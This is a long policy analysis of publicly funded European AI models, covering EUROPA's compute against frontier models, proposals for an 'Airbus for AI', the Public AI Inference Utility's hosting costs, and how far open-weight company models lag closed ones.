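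### Whether that is enough for the frontier

A training run of 10²⁵ operations is now harder to dismiss as hopelessly small. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had usually been too high.

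| Computing for EUROPA's final run | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of the EuroHPC grant | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| The whole grant | 1 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| Colosseum for three months | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| Colosseum for a year | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 160% |

The first row assumes that EUROPA needs as much room for experiments as BLOOM and Apertus 1.5 did. Domyn could get closer to the second row by running its experiments on Colosseum. The gap between EUROPA's final run and those of most Claude models would then be at most tenfold, since 10²⁶ is an upper limit and some Claude models may have taken much less.

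A tenfold gap in computing is serious but not decisive. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year, a team with a tenth of a rival's computing would be about two years behind, assuming both used the same methods. EUROPA faces a greater difficulty because it won't have its rivals' methods.

The grant is enough to train a model of the planned size, provided that Domyn uses a mixture of experts. If 40 billion of the model's 500 billion weights are active, 2 × 10²⁴ operations would cover training on about 8 trillion tokens, and the whole grant would cover more than 40 trillion. For a dense model of that size, the whole grant would cover only 3.3 trillion tokens, fewer than seven per weight, so the model would be too big for its data, as BLOOM was.

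If the final run doesn't explain most of the distance to the frontier, methods most likely do. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Companies guard that progress closely, which they would hardly bother to do if it made little difference. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

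Finding good methods also takes computing, which the figure for a final run leaves out. Researchers have to try many ideas at a reasonable scale, and most of them fail. Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic can try ideas on hundreds of thousands of chips, while the EuroHPC grant is equivalent to fewer than a thousand good ones. The statement about 10²⁶ operations is less encouraging for a public project than it first appears, because Anthropic's final runs take less computing than people thought partly as a result of the research it could do beforehand.

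Post-training probably accounts for another large part of the gap, especially in reasoning and programming. The best public evidence is OLMo 3.1, which far outscored the larger Apertus model in mathematics despite having fewer than half as many weights. Its developers publish their methods, so EUROPA can copy them and avoid Apertus's weakness in mathematics. However, EUROPA still won't have access to the feedback that companies collect from their users.

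Data and staff are harder to judge. Agreements with governments might give EUROPA better text in smaller languages than anyone else has, but they are unlikely to supply many worked examples of software engineering. Domyn has people who have completed large training runs, but it has to keep them while American companies, and Mistral in Paris, look for the same skills.

EUROPA's schedule is also slow compared with that of leading companies, which release several models a year. Domyn promised a release within a year of June 2026, and the EuroHPC grant lasts for one year. By the middle of 2027, EUROPA will be competing with models that didn't exist when the Commission set its terms.

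EUROPA has a good chance of being the strongest model yet trained with European public computing, and a fair chance of matching the best open models of 2025. It is unlikely to outperform state-of-the-art systems in general, which is what the competition asked for, but it might outperform them in some of the smaller official languages, where companies have had less reason to try. Months of training on Colosseum would improve its chances, but computing alone would not make up for the missing methods.

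### The case for trying anyway

Sharka sees the comparison differently, telling Reuters that Europe already has the computing it needs because training a frontier model takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. This is a good point about the budgets of American companies, since they use much of their hardware to answer requests, but it leaves out the hardware they use for research. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, expects falling costs to bring a "second wave" of model builders, and Sharka agrees. That seems right for models somewhat behind the frontier, where newcomers can follow published methods.

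Sharka's other argument is much weaker. Sharka told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the technology had plateaued and that the American laboratories were exaggerating its dangers to support their valuations. There is no plateau, although one would be excellent news for EUROPA because a latecomer could catch up. The charts that Kaplan published show the prediction errors of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models continuing to fall after pretraining, and these don't include the gains from reinforcement learning. Sharka is in charge of Europe's frontier model, so this view is worrying. It could lead Domyn to aim for a level of capability that other laboratories have already passed.

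The most prominent sceptic is von der Leyen, who made the original promise. On 16 September 2026, three months after the Commission had chosen EUROPA, she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence.

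Her position has considerable merit. A hospital gains more from a model that works than from one made in Europe, and most of the effort of using AI well goes into data, software and staff at the hospital. Money spent on reaching the frontier would also have to be spent again every year. But the argument depends on American and Chinese suppliers continuing to sell or give away good models on acceptable terms.

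This worries Europe's AI companies. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned in October that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models. Mensch pointed out that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the translation company DeepL, added that software firms now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

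Both sell AI models or services and would benefit if European governments agreed with them. Their argument about keeping tax revenue and jobs is weaker, because Europe would need models that customers prefer to Claude or GPT, which a public grant of this size can't provide. Their argument about limiting what a supplier can demand is stronger, because that requires only an alternative that customers could switch to without great loss. A free model a year or two behind the frontier might be good enough for translation, document search and much office work, though not for the most demanding programming.

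EUROPA makes more sense as that kind of insurance than as an attempt to win. To keep serving that purpose, though, it would need successors, and the Commission has so far paid for one model. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the initiatives from von der Leyen's September speech, announces new AI programmes for health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space, but no successor to EUROPA.

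## A jointly owned company and a shared service for running public models

A public model soon needs replacing, and somebody has to run it for people who can't run it themselves. BigScience had no organisation for either task, and the Commission has so far paid for EUROPA but not a successor. Some supporters of public models therefore want governments to copy Airbus, the European aircraft maker, instead of CERN. Unlike a laboratory, which can stop once it has published its results, a company has to deliver a product and can spend the revenue on the next one.

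Writing in the newspaper El País in 2024, Mateo Valero, the director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and a co-author called for an "AIbus". *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a proposal for a "Public AI Company". The brief's authors include Joshua Tan, who also led the ICML paper on public AI, and the economist Diane Coyle.

### Why Airbus

In the late 1960s, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas dominated the airliner market, and Europe's national manufacturers were each too small to compete. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, combined their efforts. Their governments provided money and promised in advance to buy aircraft. Each country specialised in different parts of the aircraft. For example, Britain made the wings and Germany the fuselages.

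Tan, Jackson and colleagues think that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Germany are now in the same position in AI. Companies like Mistral lack capital and struggle outside their home markets, while national laboratories train models that hardly anyone uses. They say research consortia, in which they include OpenEuroLLM and the proposals for a CERN for AI, have the "wrong incentives for product" because the partners share a fixed grant, pursue up to 20 research agendas, and receive funding that doesn't depend on anyone using the result.

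This fits BLOOM, which nobody had a lasting reason to maintain. It fits Mistral less well. Mistral has a product to sell, but by the brief's figures its chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market, so commercial incentives are evidently not enough. The brief's answer is that several countries together could afford better models than Mistral can. That is plausible, although ChatGPT also leads because it came first and people are used to it.

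Aircraft are also an imperfect comparison, as Tan, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Governments could guarantee orders for Airbus because there were few airlines, many of them close to the state, whereas chatbots have hundreds of millions of users who choose for themselves. A language model is out of date in a year or so, while an airliner sells for decades. Language models also have to compete with free alternatives, which Airbus never had to do.

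### What the members would share

The proposed members are Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and other middle powers. Each would nominate a national entity, such as a company (Mistral or Canada's Cohere) or a public laboratory (Japan's RIKEN). The company would start with about four laboratories and add others later.

The members would pretrain base models together, pool computing and expertise, and sell access under one brand through one programming interface. Each national entity would adapt the models to its country's language and culture, run them in local data centres and deal with the public. The brief compares these entities to national airlines. A Spanish AI Company would own and operate its post-trained model, much as Iberia does its planes.

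Pretraining is the obvious thing to share, because it costs the same however many countries use the result. Leaving post-training to each country is more doubtful. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming has come from post-training, and mathematics doesn't depend on language, so ten national teams would repeat some of the hardest work. The company would probably do better to share general post-training as well and have its members train only for their own languages and local knowledge.

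Tan, Jackson and colleagues leave the form of ownership open. The members might merge their laboratories, form a cooperative like the early Visa, or keep them largely independent in a federation. Governments could take shares or commit to buying the service. The brief rules out permanent national quotas and calls for milestones, with an orderly shutdown if the company misses them. These are good rules, but Airbus itself divided the work by country, and ministers may not want to pay for a company that guarantees their country no jobs or contracts.

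The brief is less definite about openness than LAION's petition. The company would begin with existing open models and look for allies among open-source developers, but the brief doesn't require it to publish every base model it trains.

Revenue would come from selling access to the models. Each country could also choose to run its national entity as a public utility, like a water company. Regulators usually let such a company collect

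allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of equipment).

Suppose the equipment cost $1 billion and the regulator allows a 6% return. For a dam written off over 50 years, depreciation and return come to $80 million in the first year. The brief suggests writing off AI equipment over two or three years. At three years, the first-year total is $393 million, so customers would pay almost five times as much per dollar of equipment, not counting electricity and staff.

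The brief budgets only for a pilot, in which ten people would spend three months building a first product from existing models. They would use about 100,000 GPU-hours, worth around $150,000. That is roughly a hundredth of the computing that CSCS contributed to Apertus, so the pilot would not pretrain a large model. Tan, Jackson and colleagues put the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion and think the company shouldn't start by building one. The pilot is a sensible way to find out whether anyone wants the product, but it postpones the decision governments will find hardest, which is whether to fund a frontier model. The brief sets no date for the company's first frontier model and doesn't divide the $2 billion among the members.

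### A partnership that might not publish its models

Three months later, 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, made a similar case for what they call bridge powers. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, adapted the Airbus brief's comparison of national strategies and likewise concluded that only a partnership could reach the frontier while protecting its members' independence. Their summary has five findings:

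1. Pooled computing could support frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would take much more investment.
2. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
3. Most training data is already public, and members could share specialised data and the cost of expert labelling.
4. The partnership should bet on research directions that don't require matching its rivals' scale.
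5. Industries that need reliable AI are a market in which these countries have advantages, such as strong data protection and the rule of law.

The second finding is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who left Canada for California twenty years ago would still count among the 87. The first is stronger. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. At 35% of their nominal speed, 79,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Together they would need about six weeks for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is more computation than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took.

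The partnership could therefore carry out a competitive final training run. As with EUROPA, the research beforehand would be harder to support. Many of these chips presumably belong to companies with other plans for them. Abecassis and colleagues expect the EU to have data centres with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would help a great deal if they are ready on time. They also project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, but they extrapolate from past growth and the figure may be too high.

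The Blueprint doesn't require open release. According to a note at the end, the founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options, and the Blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. This makes sense because Abecassis and colleagues promise domestic industries an advantage from privileged access, and publishing the weights would give the same access to countries that had paid nothing. Licensing removes the temptation to let others pay, but it would make the models club goods. The Blueprint therefore makes a case for joint development, but not necessarily for public models.

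### The Public AI Inference Utility

A small part of the Airbus idea already exists. In September 2025 the nonprofit Public AI opened the Public AI Inference Utility, where anyone can use public models through a website or a programming interface. Partners in several countries lend computing power, and a central system passes each request to one of their machines. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that the service is needed because national supercomputing centres can train models but aren't set up to answer public requests around the clock.

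The first donors included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Austrian host Exoscale, AI Singapore, the British company Cudo Compute, Switzerland's CSCS and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports a first-month allocation of more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters, which is about 160 accelerators running continuously. This was more than the amount requested in the Airbus brief for its three-month pilot.

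The Utility opened with Apertus, still its main model, and Singapore's SEA-LION. It later added EuroLLM and Spain's Alia. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week, and AWS (2026) reported thousands of daily users by June 2026. AWS is a donor with an interest in the project's success, but its figure is small enough to be credible. It is also far smaller than the audience of any well-known commercial chatbot.

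Public AI supports the free service with donated computing and advertising. It hopes for regular contributions from governments and plans paid tiers for people who need more. Donors can withdraw, however, and relying on Amazon is awkward for a service meant to reduce dependence on big American companies. This dependence is limited because Public AI can move the same weights to another host, and it has already spread traffic across several partners.

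By default, the Utility doesn't use people's conversations for training. This is good for privacy but gives up much of the feedback that would make public hosting worth paying for. Public AI plans to let users volunteer their data. If few do, public models will gain little from the arrangement except users.

### What each answer costs

Anyone can copy the weights of Apertus for free, but someone has to pay for the machines that run it. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes a plan for the Utility's launch in Zurich that called for 24 Nvidia A100 accelerators over three months and took about $124,000 of donated credits. That is about $2.40 per GPU-hour, or $57 an hour for all 24.

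Public AI planned for about 2,500 people using the service at once. Suppose each of them asks a question every five minutes. The machines then answer 30,000 questions an hour, and each answer costs

$57 ÷ 30,000 ≈ $0.0019,

or about a fifth of a cent. But the machines also cost $57 an hour at four in the morning, when few people are asking anything. If average traffic is a quarter of the peak, the cost rises to about three-quarters of a cent per answer.

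If a million people each ask ten questions a day, the service must produce 3.65 billion answers a year, at a cost of about $28 million. The 10 million GPU-hours that CSCS contributed to Apertus were worth $20–30 million. A successful free model could therefore cost as much to run each year as it cost to train.

The estimate could be wrong by several times in either direction, because 2,500 users was a target that Public AI based on the launch of Meta's Llama 3. The credits lasted much longer than expected, which Public AI attributes to processing many requests together and sending some of them to cheaper Intel machines. The smaller Apertus model also needs only about a ninth as many operations per token as the larger one. Reasoning raises the cost, since a model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering costs roughly ten times as much to run.

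Abecassis and colleagues observe that the cost of inference depends on how many users a country has, while the cost of training doesn't. This suggests that members could divide the bill fairly by training the model together and each paying for its own people's use. Poorer countries would then have free weights but no money to run them, which is one reason to want a shared service.

### Whether the public should pay for hosting

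In their ICML paper, Tan and colleagues argue that open-source software succeeded because anyone with an ordinary computer could use it, change it and pass it on. This isn't true of large models at any stage. The paper concludes that open release won't make AI widely accessible unless public institutions share the costs and stay accountable for the results. It also calls on companies to make commitments on openness and safety.

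Their most interesting evidence comes from coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own. Companies sell their best agents through subscriptions that are several times cheaper than paying per token, but subscribers generally have to work inside the company's software. Volunteers who use these subscriptions to maintain open-source projects show the company how skilled programmers correct mistakes and judge finished work. The open-source community can therefore help improve closed models even as it builds tools meant to compete with them. Public money would not easily change this, because these volunteers would switch only to a public agent that was nearly as good.

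Tan and colleagues also respond to the objection that commercial hosts already run open models, saying that public money would support those hosts rather than replace them. That support is hard to justify for popular models, which users can take to other hosts, but easier for models with few users. The larger Apertus model ties up expensive accelerators whether ten people or a thousand are using it, so a commercial host has little reason to keep EuroLLM or Alia running for a small audience. A shared public service can keep such models available, and ordinary processors may be enough to run the smallest ones.

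Others think governments should regulate companies instead of building an alternative. Tan and colleagues accept that regulation is essential but think it does little to guarantee people a usable service. They are right that a law against harmful conduct won't produce a model that works in Romansh. But regulation can also require companies to provide a service. The utility model in the Airbus brief is a form of regulation, with price caps and a duty to serve everyone, and a government could in principle impose similar rules on a private company. That would be difficult for a small country whose suppliers are all abroad, because they could leave its market.

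Canada has made roughly the choice that the paper recommends. It gave up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

The objection that public projects are slow and easily captured by special interests is harder to answer. Tan and colleagues point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and argue that governments already spend money on AI and could spend it better. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but not how often they do. The Airbus brief itself mentions the delays to the ITER fusion reactor and the infighting at Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Hubble was launched with a faulty mirror, which astronauts corrected three years later. The telescope was still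 worth having because it has worked for decades, but an AI model that arrived three years late would be of little use.

But public laboratories aren't always slow. The Apertus team released version 1.5 less than eleven months after version 1.0. A few universities that already work together can evidently move faster than a consortium of governments, which supports the Airbus brief's advice to start with a handful of laboratories. Capture is more likely to be a problem once national champions both belong to the company and apply for its contracts.

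### Coordinating what already exists

Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), who helped write the *Public AI* white paper, recommend a less centralised approach in *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. They want the EU to coordinate its existing programmes and direct them towards public goals. They see computing, data, models, applications and software as layers of one system that the EU currently funds piecemeal. They don't propose a new company or argue against one.

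The proposal centres on a family of permanently open and democratically governed models, some large and general, others small and specialised. Tarkowski and Sieker want the large ones to be state of the art but accept that matching the best commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. Europe would pool computing, data and software with partners such as Britain, Norway, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India, but without forming a jointly owned company like Airbus.

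They also insist that publicly funded models be open, which the EU has not always required. The winners of its 2024 competition for computing time could release their models under a non-commercial licence, or publish their research findings without releasing the models. A company whose taxes had helped pay for a model under such a licence could not legally build a product on it.

Tarkowski and Sieker's most practical recommendations concern gigafactories, the very large data centres that the EU plans to subsidise. A centre with 100,000 chips needs customers, and Mistral is the only European company that regularly trains leading models. They therefore want the centres to serve many smaller users, store open data and models, and offer public inference. Something like the Inference Utility could then run there without depending on donated credits.

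Coordination can begin without a treaty, and one team's failure doesn't stop the others, but nobody has to deliver a finished model. Better coordination alone also wouldn't solve the EU's shortage of computing for public models, because the existing projects used so little computing even when combined. The two proposals could complement each other, since a jointly owned laboratory would be the large, steady customer that the gigafactories lack, and the gigafactories could run its models for the public.

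### Canada's investment in Cohere

Governments committed large sums in 2026, but Canada's largest commitment went to a private company. Canada presented an AI sovereignty plan in June, a day after the European Commission unveiled its own plan to reduce dependence on American technology (PYMNTS, *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). In September the Canadian government promoted an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, 2026).

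On 29 October, while welcoming EU leaders to a summit in Montreal, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, which develops language models for businesses. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes this as a commercial investment alongside Nvidia, the telecommunications company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. Cohere had announced in April that it would merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*).

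Such investments respond to a reasonable fear of depending on foreign AI. AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had pulled its top models from foreign markets. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, responded by warning Europe about this dependence. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the withdrawal showed that customers of closed models can lose access through no fault of their own, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded.

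A merger across two countries, backed by public money, is the closest anyone has come to an Airbus for AI. It is far larger than the brief's pilot, and the merged company has customers and engineers from the start. But an equity stake neither obliges Cohere to publish anything nor gives Canadians a right to use its models. Tan, Jackson and colleagues also warn that foreign companies may buy national champions after the public has helped them grow, as the American chip maker AMD did with Finland's Silo AI. The Canadian government's shares may make such a sale less likely. If the government also wanted public models, it could have made open release of the base models a condition of the money.

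## Open models released by companies, and what they mean for concentration

A government that wants a free language model can download one. Companies in China and the United States publish the weights of models far more capable than Apertus or EuroLLM, so anyone who wants to train another at public expense has to explain what taxpayers would get for their money. Supporters of public AI usually answer that companies can stop publishing at any time, and that without public models a few companies would control the technology. Meta's and Alibaba's actions in 2026 tested the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on which part of the AI industry it refers to.

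### What companies give away

The strongest free models come from China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) all publish large models. Alibaba used to keep its biggest models, the Max class, closed. According to Yicai's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), it had published the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max by mid-August 2026, when it added a smaller model with 27 billion weights. TMTPost's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次* reports more than 460 Qwen models, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models made by others. Apertus had about four million downloads after a year. Both download totals probably include a lot of automated traffic, but that can't explain a gap this large.

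American companies have also become more willing to release open models. OpenAI long opposed publishing its leading models, as Linåker and colleagues recount, but in August 2025 it released two models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the larger with about 120 billion weights. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released a model called Inkling in July 2026. Meta followed in October and Amazon on 1 December.

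Hardly any of the open models that companies release are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Anyone who needs to know what data a model was trained on still has few choices besides Apertus, OLMo and K2.

### How far behind they are

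*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag, measured in days. For each major open model, it identifies the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many benchmarks on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

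The lag depends partly on when one measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The lag at release, which developers like to advertise, is therefore shorter than the lag users experience.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, averages the gap on its own capability index. Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3.

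| What the comparison covers | Period | Lag of the best open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Progress Index, American open models only (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

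These comparisons all set open models against models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best existing model than the comparisons suggest.

Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work better than others. By Mozilla's account, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1, led in building web pages but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional work that experts graded. On the Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Fable's answer about

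1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%

of the time, which is noticeable but not crushing. The gap was much wider in finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

Small differences in score mean little, because developers ran most of these tests themselves. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, half a point behind a closed OpenAI model. Meta lists the same Kimi model at 85 in its own comparison.

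The free company models are three to seven months behind the paid ones, while Apertus, the public model, is around two years behind. On capability alone, nobody would pick Apertus for general work in English.

### Whether companies can take their openness back

Tan and colleagues reply that access on a company's terms is "subject to unilateral revocation". Their examples are Meta's retreat from Llama and Alibaba's withdrawal of free access to Qwen Code. Both happened, but Meta has since partly reversed course, and Alibaba's decision did not involve model weights.

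Meta had been the leading American publisher of open models since 2023. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model when it came out in July 2024. Mark Zuckerberg said open release would build an ecosystem in which more users would make Llama better. Tan and colleagues later cited a report that Llama 4 would be the last of the family. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). The Next Web (2026) was sceptical, suggesting that Meta wanted to keep its improvements from rivals while it tried to catch up with them.

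Meta did open later versions. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta described it as the most capable US open-weight model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and this was true for less than seven weeks, until Amazon released Ergo.

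*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) lists the new licence's conditions. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. A publicly owned electricity grid, the kind of user supporters of public AI have in mind, would therefore probably have to use a different model.

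Meta closed its best model for about six months and then reopened it with restrictions. This confirms that a company can change course at will, but it is poor evidence that companies will stop releasing free models, because Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba published strong ones in the meantime.

Qwen Code is a program that writes and edits software with the help of a model. On 15 April 2026, Alibaba ended the free allowance of hosted requests for people who signed in with a Qwen account. Existing users could finish their remaining quota, and Qwen recommended three paid hosts, including two outside companies, OpenRouter and Fireworks. Tan and colleagues write that Alibaba removed access to the free version, which is broader than the change Qwen announced. Anyone could still install the program. Alibaba had stopped paying for other people's inference, which is a good argument for a public hosting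 service like the Inference Utility but not for training a public model.

Alibaba's licence terms are a better guide to its intentions than the end of a free trial. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from an open-weight Qwen model. A week later, Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0, which allows no such charge. In November it launched a new flagship through its cloud service, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Its intentions will be clearer when it decides whether to release that model's weights, and on what terms.

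None of these decisions took anything away from people who already had the weights. Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable, and although Meta's Llama licence is not, Meta would have a hard time collecting the copies. Downloaded models do go out of date, however, and it is possible to estimate how soon that would matter. Suppose every company stopped publishing today. The best free model is about 3 months behind the frontier and would fall one month further behind every month. A public laboratory that stayed 24 months behind would overtake it after

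24 − 3 = 21 months.

Until then, a government would do better to store a copy of Kimi. The public model would probably take longer than that to overtake the old company weights, because people could keep improving them with post-training. The public laboratory might also slow down without free company models to learn from, since the Apertus team uses Qwen to rate answers and write training material. A public model is therefore insurance against a long interruption in company releases, and it would help only if an experienced team were already at work when the interruption began.

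Business decisions alone seem unlikely to cause a long interruption in the supply of new open models, because the companies have different reasons to publish and these won't all disappear at once. Nvidia sells the chips on which free models run, while Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers. Linåker and colleagues describe a leaked memo in which Google developers recommended "letting open source work for us". Moonshot and Z.ai have less to sell besides their models, so they are probably more likely to stop releasing them openly. The greater danger is political, because Beijing could cut off most of the new supply with one decision. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

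### OLMo and the non-profit route

A government can also pay a non-profit to build open models, which requires no treaty and doesn't depend on one company's strategy. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle, develops the fully open OLMo models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $75 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, and Nvidia added support worth $77 million. Nvidia's gift has an obvious business purpose, since the models will run on its chips. The NSF's contribution alone is worth more than twice the computing used for the first Apertus.

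The best argument for this route is that OLMo 3.1 easily beat the larger Apertus 1.5 in mathematics with much less computing. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-weight model on roughly 6 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the total for the first version of the 70-billion-weight Apertus. But OLMo 3.1 came out only a few months after the award, so Ai2's earlier funders presumably deserve most of the credit. It also trailed Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5 in the Apertus team's tests.

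Good results have not brought OLMo many users. Tan and colleagues collected these monthly download figures from Hugging Face in late January 2026:

| Model | Developer | Purpose | Downloads per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAP | LAION | Matching sounds with text | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | Language | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | Language | 900,000 |
| OLMo 3-7B | Ai2 | Language | 170,000 |

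Tan and colleagues conclude that rich companies train most of the open models people use, and that LAION kept up because it had public supercomputers. They are surely right about the companies, but these numbers are rough evidence for it. Llama 3.1 had been out for a year and a half and OLMo 3 for about two months. Developers had built Llama into tutorials and other software, and few of them replace a component that works.

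Downloads are also a bad measure of quality. Pythia dates from 2023 and is much weaker than OLMo 3, yet it had five times as many downloads. Researchers like it because EleutherAI saved many copies from different points in training, which lets them study how a model learns. And a program that fetches a model each time it starts on a new server adds to the count without adding a user, which may explain much of CLAP's 14 million. CLAP is a small specialised model, and its success is good evidence that public computing can produce something widely useful, but it doesn't show whether the same approach would work for a large language model, which costs far more to train and run.

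Scientists ought to be natural users of models like OLMo. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tracked the use of 1,629 foundation models in half a million papers. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists used or adapted had open weights. Scientists adapted open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%, which makes sense because owners of closed models restrict what outsiders can change.

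The use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open ones. Fast growth is easier from a tiny base, but this rate multiplies use about 140 times in three years. Much of the growth came from very large language models. The free models of 2026 might have slowed this trend, but the data stop in 2024.

The models scientists actually used look quite unlike the product of a CERN for AI. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, the typical model was at least three years old, and image models accounted for 62% of all use. Papers that used larger models got more citations, about 1.2 times as many for every tenfold increase in size, but this may be because well-funded groups can better afford both large models and good research. A public laboratory that wanted to help scientists would probably build several small, well-documented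 models for different fields before building a giant one.

### Chips, data, models and distribution

The argument about concentration is that only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model, so everyone else has to buy access on those companies' terms. Revenue from customers pays for more chips, and customers' corrections improve the next model, so latecomers fall further behind. As schools, hospitals and ministries come to rely on these systems, the companies gain influence over public life that voters can't take away at an election. A free model is supposed to break this cycle by giving everyone an alternative to buying access. LAION's petition was based on the same worry about a few corporations.

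The argument is sound but incomplete, because it treats AI as one market. A company's power can come from owning the chips, the data, the model, or the product through which people use the model. Free weights affect these sources of power very differently.

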